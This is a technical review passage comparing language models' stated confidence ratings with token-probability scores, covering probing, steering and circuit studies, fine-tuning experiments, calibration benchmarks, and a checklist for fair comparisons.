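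It is also less certain that the model forms an estimate every time it answers a question. The rating prompt opens by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, so Gemma may already have been reviewing the answer when it reached the line break. The experiments show that Gemma forms the estimate before the prompt requests a rating, but an ordinary conversation has no such opening.

The patching and swapping results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But in Magistral, replacing the line break's activations with an average did not disrupt the ratings. The end of the reasoning trace held similar information, so the model had another source for it.

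### Why the rating can differ from the probabilities and rank no better

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how well token probabilities predicted Gemma's confidence ratings. They summarized the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and first and last values. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, the rating Gemma gave the same question in the first run explained 40%.

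The 38% measures how much a simple linear model can read from the activations, and Gemma may not use all of it. The researchers could also read confidence at positions where steering had no effect. At the line break, they could read it best at layer 40, well after the layers where changing the activations there affected the rating.

Yet the richer signal did not rank the answers better. The stated rating separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's mean log-probability. Both results can hold because predicting the rating and predicting correctness are different tasks. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.57 with the true chance that an answer is right, and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32. Each then explains about 10% of the variance in the other, even though they predict correctness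 equally well. Other inputs to the rating can therefore account for much of its variance without making it more accurate.

Part of that remainder seems to be the model's own judgment of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its trivia answers again and asked whether each was correct. It judged 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the log-probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Its earlier stated confidence did (0.74), and a classifier using the line-break activations did better (0.89).

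Roughly five in six of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong. But a low rating and a later rejection are both judgements by the same model, so they can agree and both be wrong. Stated confidence was slightly worse than the log-probabilities at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76, but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* separates the two kinds of content more directly. Four chat models, including GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Later they chose whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already linked this choice to internal confidence signals. Kumaran subtracted from each rating the part that the answer's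 token probability could predict. The remainder predicted the later choice with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.49, about chance. When the part predictable from the ratings was instead subtracted from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69.

Activations just after the answer showed the same split. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear classifier predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the prompt had not yet mentioned the choice, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. This suggests that a chat model's rating combines a weak estimate of correctness with a tendency to stand by the answer. However, the subtraction works only where token probability predicts correctness well, which it does not do for the final answers of reasoning models.

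### Separate directions for accuracy and for confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the same gap in the geometry of the activations. They studied base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. To measure a model's actual chance of success on a question, they sampled 50 answers and counted how many were right. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only how likely it was to solve the problem.

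On questions left out of their training, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in success rates and the confidence probe up to 85% of the variance in ratings. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen's base model. The model therefore contained usable information about its chance of success that had little influence on the ratings.

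"Nearly unrelated" describes the directions but is too strong for the scores. Scores along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated, because the activations along them may rise and fall together across questions. Miao and Ungar checked this and found correlations of up to 0.40 between the best-matched combinations of the two sets of directions. Ratings can therefore carry some information about accuracy, as Gemma's did, even when the cosine between the directions is close to zero.

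The researchers also compared a prompt that asks only for a rating with one that asks for both a rating and a solution. For each prompt, they computed a new pair of directions by subtracting the average activations for low-scoring cases from those for high-scoring ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect".

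The name implies more than the researchers tested. The joint prompt tells the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore shows an effect of the instructions, since the model had not yet done any reasoning that could contaminate the rating. The ratings in their study also concern a problem the model has yet to solve, whereas Gemma rated an existing answer.

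Their correction has two stages. A probe reads the activations at the end of the question and predicts the model's chance of success, and isotonic regression fitted on labelled questions adjusts that prediction. In a separate pass, the researchers ask the model only for a rating and steer the activations along a confidence direction, choosing the strength that brings the average rating to the predicted value. The table gives the ECE on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

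| Model | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures give improvements of 3.4 to 10.6 times. The figures compare the average of 50 ratings with the success rate over 50 attempts, so they are not comparable with ECEs for single answers.

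The steering experiments show that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. A direction built from mathematics problems also shifted ratings on trivia questions, strongly in Llama (from 24% to 77% at the highest strength) and weakly in Qwen (from 59% to 64%). Directions from the base models also shifted the chat models' ratings.

What the direction represents is less clear. The researchers built it by giving the model the same question with different notes attached, some of which told it to keep its confidence below 20 or 30. This holds the question's difficulty constant, but the direction may largely represent compliance with an instruction to write low numbers. The corrected rating is also, in effect, the probe's prediction passed through the model's output. Anyone with the access needed to steer the model could use that prediction directly, and the comparison doesn't include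 this simpler option.

### Components that raise ratings on wrong answers

A direction gives little information about which parts of the network produce the high ratings. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for those parts in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the wrong answer replaced by the correct one. They measured confidence as the average logit of high ratings, such as 80 and 90, minus the average logit of low ratings, such as 10 and 20, at the point where the rating begins.

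They kept only the wrong answers for which substituting the correct answer sharply reduced this gap. They then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to the difference. A network of such connections is called a circuit. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. The most influential components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets. In Qwen, for example, eight of the ten most important components on one set of trivia questions were also in the top ten on each of the other two sets.

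Zhao and colleagues conclude that this circuit writes confidence in the answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is true. In their control experiment on Qwen, the gap fell by 8.5 when they put in the correct answer, by 7.7 when they put in a different plausible but wrong answer, and by 8.7 when they put in an unrelated phrase, such as "board game" for a question about a man's occupation.

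All the replacements were answers the model had not chosen, so the circuit may respond to how likely the model was to give an answer. That would bring this part of the rating closer to the answer probability. The study did not test this possibility. It found an entirely different set of leading components for the wrong answers whose gap rose when the correct answer was substituted, so the circuit doesn't explain every high rating on a wrong answer.

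Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten most important components while the model was rating its answers. They did this by subtracting the average difference between the original and altered conversations, scaled by a strength between 0 and 1. They compared the result with Platt scaling, which needs only the ratings and some labelled answers. These are the ECEs:

| Model and questions | Raw rating | Platt scaling | Best steering |
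|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA (trivia) | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen (search queries) | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling had the lower ECE in every case, even though the steering column shows results at the best strength for each row. The researchers offer the improvement from steering as further evidence that these components cause high ratings, and it is good evidence for that. They were not trying to beat recalibration.

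The remaining ratings are probably not more informative. For Llama on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration improved while the Brier score worsened, the ratings had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model was moving towards one low rating for everything. The study reports no AUROC.

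### Teaching Gemma to state what its samples show

If the activations contain more information about correctness than the rating does, training might bring that information into the rating. Cacioli tested this on Gemma 3 4B in the experiment described earlier, which trained the model to rate its answers according to how often it succeeded in ten attempts. He had reason to expect a gain because, before training, linear probes on the activations had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and position, while the stated ratings were barely better than chance.

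Cacioli pre-registered the experiment by publicly filing a plan, including a rule for when to stop, before collecting the results. The plan excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong, to keep the model from learning false answers. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%. A model can fit such data by always writing 95%, and the trained model did almost exactly that. Accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, and under the rule Cacioli had to stop.

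The later attempt, which did improve the ratings, used all 2,000 questions. Gemma had been right in all ten attempts on 963 questions and in none on 729, so about 85% of the targets were at one end of the scale or the other. That explains why the trained model wrote only 5% or 95%. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501, or chance. The gain therefore came from matching the targets to their questions, not from practice in writing ratings.

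Cacioli set the targets by counting correct answers against an answer key, so they differ from the model's agreement with itself. A question to which Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times got a target of 5%, whereas agreement alone would have given it a high target. He also compares the trained ratings with the ten-attempt count, which had an AUROC of 0.999, and concludes that training kept about three quarters of the available signal. But a count of correct attempts is almost identical to the label it predicts, and nobody could compute it for a new question. The probes are a fairer benchmark, and the best one, applied to the model before training, outperformed the trained ratings.

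The result also does not show that the ratings now draw on the signal that the probes found. The training changed the answers too, making them less accurate, so the model may have ended up with answers that were easier to sort into right and wrong. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. The trained model also wrote its answers in a new, shorter format, and the shuffled control gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions, so it is hard to say how much of that gain came from the format. Cacioli ran the training on one model with one random seed.

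## Comparing the scores on the same answers

Work on activations helps explain why stated confidence and token probabilities differ, but choosing between them requires comparing them on the same answers. Published comparisons disagree. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than an answer probability estimated from samples, while Xiong and colleagues got better results from agreement among samples than from stated confidence. Later studies also disagree, partly because researchers extract, rescale and evaluate the scores differently.

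### Certain or uncertain

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer factual questions in a few words and then add "certain" or "uncertain". Their token score was equivalent to the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and they used a threshold to turn it into a verdict of certain or uncertain. They compared the two sets of verdicts by "alignment", the share of answers that were either right and judged certain or wrong and judged uncertain.

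Some questions are real Google searches. The others are "Parent" questions, which ask who a celebrity's mother or father is, and "Child" questions, which name the parent and ask for a child and are much less common. The last column gives the alignment from using the same verdict for every answer, whichever verdict is right more often.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated | Token score | One verdict for all |
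|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, searches | 29.6% | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, searches | 42.3% | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Parent | 57.8% | 62.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Child | 13.2% | 68.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

The token score had higher alignment than stated confidence for every model and question set. Ni and colleagues concluded that both scores work better on less common questions and that the token score's lead is larger there. But GPT-3.5 Turbo got 87% of the Child questions wrong, so calling every answer uncertain gives an alignment of 86.8%. The token score added 1.4 points to that baseline, compared with 18.9 points on the Parent questions.

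The token score's advantage over the stated verdict is also larger on the common Parent questions when measured by rank correlation with correctness, which needs no threshold. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were 0.58 for the token score and 0.18 for the stated verdict on Parent questions, and 0.42 and 0.37 on Child questions. The gap also narrowed for GPT-3.5 Instruct, whose stated verdict was slightly ahead on Child questions (0.44 against 0.41).

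The comparison also favored the token score. Ni and colleagues chose its threshold using the correct answers to a fifth of the questions, and the best threshold varied widely between question sets. They made no such correction to the stated verdicts, which were far too confident. Llama-2 labeled only 19% of its answers uncertain, although 70% were wrong.

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, measured how closely the probabilities of the option tokens agreed with the certainty the model expressed when asked. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 had the highest average, 0.42 over a wide range of tasks. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the correlation over individual answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. When they sorted the answers by token score into ten equal groups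 and compared group averages, it rose to 0.75 or more in six of eight cases. Group averages hide disagreements about single answers, which matter when a program uses a score to decide whether to accept a reply.

### Hedging as a third score

Tao and colleagues compared three scores on MMLU-Pro, using 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The scores were a stated number, a token score and a hedging score. For the hedging score, a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated how much doubt each reply conveyed through words such as "probably" or "might". The hedging score generally had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the other two.

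The result is useful when people will read the replies, because the hedging score measures the doubt a reader sees. But the score's AUROC is misleadingly high for the smallest models. Many of their replies broke the instructions or contained no hedging, and the judge tended to rate such replies as doubtful. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the score detected failure to follow the format as well as doubt about the answer.

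The token score covered the whole reply, so it also depended on how predictably the model phrased its reasoning. The study doesn't show that hedging would beat the probability of the answer tokens alone.

A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of any of its scores. GPT-4.1 was accurate but badly calibrated, while the open model Qwen3-235B was less accurate but gave more reliable scores. Within the Qwen3 family, stated confidence and token scores improved with model size up to a point. The 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive, but the two smallest (0.6 and 1.7 billion) were often close to guessing. Models also judged their answers better in subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics, than in subjects that depend on recall, such as law and history.

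### One data set, three winners on ECE

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives a clearer comparison because both scores apply to the same chosen option. Four models each answered 1,000 hard factual questions with four options. The token score was the probability of the chosen option. The stated score came from a separate prompt that showed the model its answer and asked for one of the ten phrases described earlier.

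The researchers used another 1,000 labelled questions to recalibrate both scores, fitting a single temperature to the token probabilities and an isotonic regression to the ratings.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated, recalibrated | ECE, token | ECE, token, recalibrated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
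| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Whether stated confidence or the token score has the lower ECE depends on which scores the researcher recalibrates. With neither recalibrated, stated confidence has the lower ECE for three of the four models. The researchers' main comparison uses raw stated confidence (ECE 0.16 to 0.27) and recalibrated token scores (0.03 to 0.11), and the token score has the lower ECE for all four models. With both recalibrated, stated confidence has the lower ECE for all four.

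The last result is the least meaningful, because recalibration can bring the ECE near zero even for a score that hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC favours the token score for every model, by 0.10 to 0.20, and recalibrating the ratings can't close that gap. (The paper treats the token score's AUROC as unaffected by the temperature too. That is nearly right, but the probability of the chosen option depends on all four logits, so a new temperature can change the order of a few answers.)

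The ratings were poor at detecting errors, but they helped predict which questions a model would decline. When the researchers let the models decline to answer, the token score and the rating each improved these predictions for all four models. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

Users also can't rely on the model to apply a confidence threshold. In another test, the prompt told GPT-4o to judge its confidence privately and answer only if that confidence was above a given percentage. When its recalibrated token score was 80%, it declined half the time even though the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma almost never declined under the same prompt unless the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried twenty rewordings and kept the one that worked best. A program that needs a threshold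 would do better to get the score and apply the threshold itself.

### Stated confidence against P(True)

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, compares stated confidence with P(True) on small chat models. Each model answered 500 questions from each of GSM8K, MMLU, a school science test and TruthfulQA, and rated its confidence with a digit from 0 to 9. The stated score was the average of the possible digits weighted by their probabilities, so both scores used token probabilities.

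The evidence that plain P(True) is better than stated confidence is thin, although the thesis starts from the claim that it is consistently better. On Llama 3.2 3B, plain P(True) had an ECE of 0.161, against 0.170 for the stated score. The larger gains came after Hedna also computed P(True) for rival answers and scaled each answer's value relative to theirs.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, P(True) against rivals | AUROC, stated | AUROC, P(True) against rivals |
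|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.510 | 0.694 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.558 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.600 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.684 | 0.718 |

P(True) against rivals had a higher AUROC than the stated score for all four models, but it needed five extra passes per question. The stated score was produced without a comparison with rivals, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin found such comparisons very helpful for stated ratings. Hedna also chose a scaling constant for each model from preliminary runs of the P(True) score, which probably lowered that score's ECE.

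P(True) ranked Gemma's and Phi's answers fairly well, but its values were far enough off that a constant equal to each model's accuracy would have had a better Brier score (0.250 against 0.259 for Gemma, and 0.222 against 0.227 for Phi). For Qwen 2.5 3B, P(True) against rivals had a slightly higher ECE than the stated score at every scaling constant Hedna tried (0.257 at best, against 0.247).

Hedna then trained the models, without labelled answers, to bring their stated confidence closer to P(True). This cut Llama 3.2 3B's ECE from 0.170 to 0.050, but its Brier score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.244 that a constant confidence would score. Phi's AUROC fell from 0.600 to 0.521.

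### Changing only the scoring context

The researchers in all these comparisons chose one place to read the token probabilities. Kim and Kang tested how much that choice matters. They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the label marking the answer right or wrong the same, and changed only the scoring context.

The comparison covered five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU. Each of the 20 settings paired one model with one question set and had 734 to 1,155 answers. The models answered in free text, without seeing answer options. The prompt, one of Tian and colleagues', asked for the best guess and the probability that it was correct. The token score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

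Kim and Kang read that score in three contexts:

- The bare context has the question and the label "Answer:" in the user's turn, and the answer opens the assistant's turn.
- The second context moves the label "Answer:" to the start of the assistant's turn.
- The third is the prompt that produced the answer. The user's turn contains the full request for a guess and a probability, and the assistant's turn starts with "Guess:".

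These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Average token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | |
| Token score, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.149 |
| Token score, label moved | 0.297 | 0.549 | 0.185 |
| Token score, prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

To compare the scores, Kim and Kang define a gap for each measure $M$ and context $X$:

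$$g_X = M(\text{stated}) - M(\text{token score in } X)$$

The stated score is fixed, so any change in the gap comes from the token score. Moving from the bare context to the prompt that produced the answer changed the gap by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The average size of the original gap was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. The other score became the better one in 8 of the 20 settings on ECE and in 8 on AUROC, counting only settings where the confidence intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. Without that condition, the AUROC count is 13.

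The token score's average ECE is nearly the same in the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308) because large improvements in some settings cancelled large losses in others. The average token score rose from about 0.15 in the first context to about 0.73 in the second, the prompt that produced the answer. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the minimum ECE is therefore 0.55 in the first context and 0.03 in the second. For a model that is right 30% of the time, it is 0.15 in the first and 0.43 in the second. Kim and Kang's results follow this pattern, with the token score better calibrated in the prompt that produced the answer in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50% and in none where it was below 50%.

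A change of scale can't explain the rise in AUROC. In all 20 settings, the token score ranked answers better when it was taken from the prompt that produced them, and its average AUROC rose from well below that of the stated score to above it. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. It was weaker in the base versions of the five models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings, but three of those base models gave a readable answer and rating for fewer than 40% of the questions.

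### Why the instruction matters most

The prompt that produced the answer differs from the bare context in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts to the bare context one at a time. Every row below uses the same answers, and the assistant's turn always starts with "Guess:".

| User's turn | AUROC, token score | Average token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.719 | 0.582 |
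| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The largest gain came from telling the model to give only a short answer, probably because a chat model often replies to a bare question in a full sentence. If the fixed answer is "Paris", its probability then depends largely on whether the reply starts with the bare name or with something like "The capital of France is". The format has little to do with whether Paris is right, so it adds noise to the ranking. Once the instruction settles the format, the probability of "Paris" depends more on which city the model would name. This is another case of the paraphrase problem, since the full sentence is a different wording of the same answer.

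The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. In this version, even the bare context included an instruction to reply with one letter, and the context mattered much less. The AUROC changed by 0.043 on average, and which score was better never changed. The ECE changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two question sets.

Asking for a probability did not change the ranking but raised the token score from 0.663 to 0.732. The size of each effect depends on the order of the edits. When the prompt used "Answer:" instead of "Guess:", asking for a probability lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709.

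An answer also tends to score higher in the prompt that produced it, because the model picked it there by taking the most probable token at each step. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers with an instruction asking only for a short guess. The two sets had almost the same average token score in the bare context, but in the confidence prompt, the answers generated with that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

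They then repeated the comparison with the second set of answers. The token score again ranked answers best in the prompt that had produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the confidence prompt and 0.573 with the bare question. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.708. Describing a baseline as "a prompt without a confidence request" is not precise enough, because both the bare question and the request for a short guess fit that description. Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token score from the bare question, but a slightly lower one than the token score from the request for a short guess.

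### Other choices that change the winner

Kim and Kang measured three other choices in the same way. The table gives the average change in the gap when each one varies.

| Choice | ECE, bare context | ECE, original prompt | AUROC, bare context | AUROC, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match as the rule for a right answer | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| First token instead of geometric mean | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
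| Different way of estimating ECE | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | | |

The usual grading rule accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or a reference answer contained it. Exact match is stricter and lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average. The exact-match figures leave out TruthfulQA, where almost no answer matches exactly. In the bare context, the token score was mostly too low and the stated score too high, so the drop brought accuracy closer to the token score and further from the stated score. In the original prompt, both scores were too high, and the drop made them worse by about the same amount.

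The method of estimating ECE mattered least. The better score switched in the same number of settings with anywhere from 5 to 50 equal-width bins.

The three contexts and the two ways of combining tokens give six reasonable comparisons of the same answers. In 17 of the 20 settings, stated confidence had the better AUROC in some of these comparisons and the token score had the better AUROC in others. The same was true of ECE in 9 settings.

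Some programs might compute the token score of the reference answer instead of the model's own, which is a mistake. In Kim and Kang's test, this raised the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 with the original prompt. The score looks good at spotting errors because the reference answer gets a high probability when the model knows the answer, but nobody has a reference answer for a new question.

Kim and Kang also examined twelve published studies that compare the two kinds of score. The studies use fifteen methods of getting a probability-based score and don't specify the scoring context for four of them. Ni et al. and Tao et al. read token probabilities under a prompt that also asks for confidence, while Kumar et al. use a prompt that doesn't.

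This difference fits some of the published disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that token scores did better, and their prompt was close to the one under which token scores had the higher AUROC in Kim and Kang's tests. The difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because stated confidence had the worse average ECE in every context Kim and Kang tried, while Tian and colleagues found the opposite on larger models. Kim and Kang did not rerun the older studies, so nobody knows which of those studies' conclusions would change.

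### Rating answers the model did not write

A user may want a score for an answer that comes from another model, a database or a person. Kim and Kang tested whether stated confidence can score such answers by writing a chosen answer after "Guess:" and letting the model produce only the probability. When they inserted the model's own answer this way, its average rating changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the method itself had little effect on average ratings.

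Each reference answer was compared with a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Confidence in the right answer was only 0.056 higher on average. The right answer got a lower rating in 22% of pairs and the same rating in 46%. Ties are common when models reuse a few round numbers. Counting each tie as half a win, the right answer won about 55% of the comparisons, where chance is 50%.

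These questions were unusually hard, because a plausible wrong answer was available only where another model had made a mistake. The models' own accuracy on them was 23.6%, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't be expected to pick it out. The ratings did fall to an average of 0.183 for clearly irrelevant answers taken from other questions.

The wording of an answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted spellings for each answer. The main reference form got 0.114 more confidence than the first listed spelling, although both are right. The main form was also closer to how the models write, matching their own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the first listed spelling. When Kim and Kang used the first listed spelling as the right answer, the plausible wrong answer got slightly more confidence.

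On questions the model got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than it gave another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the reference answer. The prompt didn't say who wrote the answer, so this is probably not the same effect as ownership bias, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues produced by attributing the answer to the model. A model may be more convinced by an answer it would have given itself, whoever wrote it.

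The ratings still ranked the models' own answers with an average AUROC of 0.702. Much of this performance may therefore come from recognizing hard questions rather than from judging the particular answer.

### Recalibration does not move between contexts

Recalibration can't make up for reading a token score in the wrong context. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling to the token scores in each context and tested them on other answers. With isotonic regression fitted and tested in the same context, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the prompt that produced the answers. Because recalibration had corrected the scale in both contexts, the remaining difference mostly reflects that the scores rank answers better in the original prompt.

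They then applied the function fitted in one context to the scores from the other. The Brier score got worse in all 20 settings, with both methods and in both directions. Adding the average increase to the figures above gives about 0.32 for isotonic regression in either direction, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. Platt scaling did just as badly when fitted in the original prompt and applied in the bare context, but the increase in the other direction was only 0.049.

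A fixed threshold fails for the same reason. A rule such as "send answers below 0.5 to a person" would flag most answers in the bare context, where the average token score was 0.15, and far fewer in the original prompt, where it was 0.73.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for published studies. With two additions from the other comparisons, it also works for someone choosing a score for a real system:

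1. Generate the answers once, with the prompt and settings the system will use, and keep them fixed. Decide how to grade them before looking at any scores.
2. Make sure the stated confidence, the token score and the label all refer to the same string. If the model rates an answer from elsewhere, record its source and exact wording.
3. Save the full text that comes before the answer when the program reads the token probabilities, including the chat template and any label such as "Answer:". Save the rule for combining tokens too.
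4. Read the token probabilities in the context where the system will use them. For a model that checks its own answers, this is the prompt that produced them.
5. Report AUROC or another ranking measure beside ECE, and compare each Brier score with that of a constant equal to the model's accuracy.
6. Compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores, and call one better only if the interval excludes zero.
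7. Recalibrate both scores or neither. Fit on labelled answers from the same source and the same context, and test on different ones.

The fourth step is automatic with interfaces that return log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just written.

For the sixth step, Kim and Kang use a paired bootstrap. The program draws answers at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original. It computes the measure for both scores on that sample and records the difference. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Separate samples would add variation to the difference, because one score might be computed on harder questions than the other. Kim and Kang's intervals don't correct for multiple comparisons, so someone who tests many models or question sets should expect a few intervals to exclude zero by chance.

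They tested only short English answers from open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and graded them by string matching instead of human grading. They used one main prompt for stated confidence, though a version with a scale from 0 to 100 gave similar results. They did not test conversations with several turns.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the five models reasoned before answering, and Qwen3.5-9B ran with its thinking mode off. The token score is unlikely to keep its AUROC of 0.757 on answers that follow a long reasoning trace. The same procedure applies to a reasoning model if agreement among repeated samples replaces the token score and every sample uses the prompt the system will use.
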